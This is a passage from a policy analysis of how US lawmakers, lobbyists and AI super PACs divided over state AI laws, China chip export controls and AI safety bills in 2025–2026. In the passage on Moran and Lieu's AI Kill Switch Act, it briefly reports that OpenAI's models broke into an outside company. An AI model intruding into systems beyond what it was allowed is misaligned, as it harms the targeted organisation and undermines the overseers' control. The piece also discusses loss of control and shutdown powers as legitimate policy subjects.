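In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with President Trump's support, revived the proposal to override state AI laws (Alvarez, 2025). Hawley welcomed its failure, but he told Fox News that he agreed Congress should create a single standard and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. He therefore opposes cancelling state laws without replacing them, which is a narrower position than defending the states' right to regulate.

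Federal override of state AI laws has some Democratic support too. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Within weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort.

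### Hawks for and against safety rules

Nobody in the table has called for a pause. Hawley has gone furthest towards binding rules, with the testing bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill would apply to developers whose systems cross a set compute threshold. Hawley and Krishnamoorthi are the clearest examples of lawmakers who are tough on China and also want binding rules.

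Sen. Jim Banks is harder to classify. In May 2026 he wrote to five senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model. *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), from his office, shows that he opened the letter by praising the administration's work. Writing to friendly officials carries much less political risk for a senator than proposing a bill that would bind American companies.

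Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised loss of control at the House China committee's 2025 hearing. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into an outside company, he and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey.

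Cruz is the clearest opponent of safety rules. In 2024 he argued that heavy regulation would make America fall behind its competitors (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2024). But the table has no entry for him on chips, and he fits better among the opponents of regulation who invoke the race with China than among the hawks. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has also favoured a "light-touch" approach, but in 2023 he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar proposed that companies assess their AI systems and self-certify the safety of the riskiest ones.

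Cotton and Moolenaar, two of the most committed hawks, have no entry in the last column. More of the hawks in the table are indifferent to safety rules than actively oppose them. That gives safety advocates some room to persuade them, but a hawk who has never taken a position can also drop the subject without consequence.

### The organisations that connect the camps

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works with both camps. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who opposes overriding state AI laws. According to techyes, he also belongs to Public First Action, which is affiliated with political committees that back candidates who favour AI safeguards. ARI supported the GAIN AI Act and opposed H200 sales. MacKenzie announced in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* that ARI had also endorsed Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's lab-security bill. ARI cited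 research by the firm Gladstone AI that found cheap sabotage could disable top American labs for months.

The widest alliance formed around the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Banks introduced with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, in July 2026. AI companies may hesitate to warn each other about an attack or agree on a defense, because coordination between competitors can violate antitrust law. The bill would protect them when they cooperate in good faith against defined dangers, including theft and distillation by foreign adversaries, AI-enabled weapons, and loss of control over advanced AI. Price-fixing and other conduct unrelated to security would remain illegal.

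*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, lists endorsements from people who rarely agree. Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote only about the Chinese Communist Party. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, gave equal weight to foreign theft and "a serious loss of control". The Center for AI Safety's political arm, Google and the America First Policy Institute also endorsed the bill. It was easy to support because it would require nothing of any company. It is unclear whether companies could also use the bill to agree on a slower pace of development, which hawks and safety advocates would probably disagree about.

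In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, joined other industry groups in urging congressional leaders to leave Cotton's chip-tracking bill out of the defense bill. They argued that foreign buyers would stop trusting American products if Washington seemed to control them. Anthropic, which supports chip controls, was the exception among major AI companies.

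### Political spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and depends heavily on money from Anthropic.

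*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic has said the nonprofit may not spend the company's donations on elections. This condition matters less than it seems, because paying staff and lobbyists with Anthropic's money leaves the group more of its other money for campaigns.

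The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) put the two sides' total at $27 million and quoted Lasher's promise not to take his "cues from either of you".

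In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats overall, so party explains these results at least as well as AI money does.

The campaigns had little to do with chips for China. Voters were angrier about data centres and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But AI-safety money from Public First did help re-elect Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a China hawk who leads the Senate version of the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. He might well have won without it, since he was a Republican in a strongly Republican state.

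### The charge that safety money steers China policy

Critics of the chip controls suspect that people who fear AI itself used Washington's fear of China to get limits on compute. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation now called Coefficient Giving was funding a fellowship programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND. Jason Matheny led CSET before he helped bring about the 2022 controls. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

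The history is evidence against the idea that this money created the policy. Cotton and Marco Rubio fought Trump over ZTE in 2018, when the dispute was about telephone equipment and sanctions on Iran. Conservative institutions have reached the same conclusion for their own reasons. After the Nvidia scandal, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote for the American Enterprise Institute in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China".

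If safety donors could steer lawmakers, the last column of the table should also be fuller. These donors have had the most success where hawks already had their own reasons to agree with them. They also face a rich opponent in Nvidia. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, ran a $10 million campaign for chip sales to China and spoke with government officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026).

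The suspicion is more reasonable about details. Few congressional offices employ anyone who can judge a chip's specifications, so analysts paid by foundations can influence where a limit falls or which loophole a bill closes. Their funding should be public for that reason, but neither foundation funding nor Nvidia's commercial interest makes an estimate wrong.

### Why members of both parties agree

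Shared belief about China is the simplest explanation for the agreement, but others also fit part of the record.

Committee work is one reason Republicans and Democrats cooperate on China. Many of the bipartisan pairs sit on the same committee: Young and Kelly on Senate Intelligence, Warren and Banks on Senate Banking, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi at the head of the House China committee. Members of these committees see classified warnings and have to write bills together. In May 2026 Cotton and Warner produced an intelligence bill that would bar purchases from adversaries such as China and have property deals near intelligence sites reviewed, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Concern about China can also come before the committee work, because members who already worry about China ask for these assignments.

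Local industry explains lawmakers' positions on subsidies better than their positions on export controls. Ohio Republicans stood to gain a factory from the CHIPS and Science Act, but hardly any district gains jobs when Nvidia loses a Chinese customer. Schiff's bill is a partial exception, since it would help the AI labs in his state.

Lawmakers may also enjoy attacking a president of the other party. The White House accused Democrats of this in September 2026, saying those criticising Trump had "twiddled their thumbs" under Biden.

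In 2025 and 2026, most Republican hawks avoided criticising Trump over his chip sales but worked on bills to limit what he had allowed. This suggests that both party and their beliefs about China mattered, since beliefs alone should have led them to attack the sales as loudly as they had attacked Biden, and party loyalty alone should have led them to defend the sales. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, and the committee approved chip tracking 42 to 0 in March. Also in March, Banks joined Warren in asking the Commerce Department to reconsider Nvidia's licences, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

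These Republicans therefore seem to have legislated according to their beliefs about China, while loyalty to Trump, or fear of him, shaped what they said in public. Cotton wrote in a post quoted by Talking Points Memo that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access. That claim is fair, but he was much less outspoken about the sales Trump had approved.

Open criticism spread in November. Thune supported an inquiry into whether Nvidia's Jensen Huang had influenced American chip policy, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of BIS questioned together.

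The spying allegations that *The New York Times* published on October 29 could explain the change, as could the Republicans' heavy election losses five days later. Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as writing that the scandal had "awakened Republican hawks".

Representative Don Bacon gave more weight to the election. In an interview taped on December 3, he called it the Republicans' worst since Watergate and said the party had suffered for acting as a "rubber stamp", according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Bacon is leaving Congress and had criticised the sales earlier, so he had reason to favour this explanation. But it fits the timing, and a party fears its own president less after he has been defeated. The two events were too close together for anyone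 to separate their effects.

Democrats have not faced an equally hard test. Biden imposed the controls that most of them now defend, so they could oppose chip sales and still support him. If a Democratic president sold advanced chips to China, their reaction would show how much of their present anger is about Trump.

### Safety advocates who distrust the alliance

Safety advocates disagree about their overall strategy, and this affects how they view the hawks. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes some who want to persuade all developers to stop advancing AI and others who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The second group has an obvious reason to work with hawks if they think the responsible developers are American, while the first group has much less reason to do so.

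Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the idea of a democratic coalition racing to AGI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the winner would gain nothing it could use. He proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest and then press other countries to do the same.

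His argument is a reason for caution about the alliance's language as much as its policies. Carson said the H200 decision put America's "competitive edge" up for sale. That was a good way to reach Republicans, but Leading the Future also appeals to American competitiveness when it argues that regulation helps China. An advocate who tells Congress that the lead over China matters most will have trouble explaining later why an American company should give up part of that lead for testing.

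The controls may also add to the danger if they make the two countries more hostile. In the race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, greater hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

Defenders of the alliance between safety advocates and hawks can answer that hawks would have talked about a race anyway, and that working with them has led them to address loss of control in their bills. The Banks–Schiff bill covers it, and Moran has moved from asking about it to proposing a shutdown power. The advocates probably don't deserve all the credit, since Moran acted just after the OpenAI break-in. Still, his bill would have been less likely to find a Republican sponsor if safety advocates had treated hawks as enemies.

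The risk is smaller when advocates support a measure for their own stated reasons. They can back lab security because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, or chip tracking because a treaty would need it, without promising that America will win. The choice is harder when hawks offer to support a safety measure only in return for faster development, because accepting would leave advocates less time to make the measure work.
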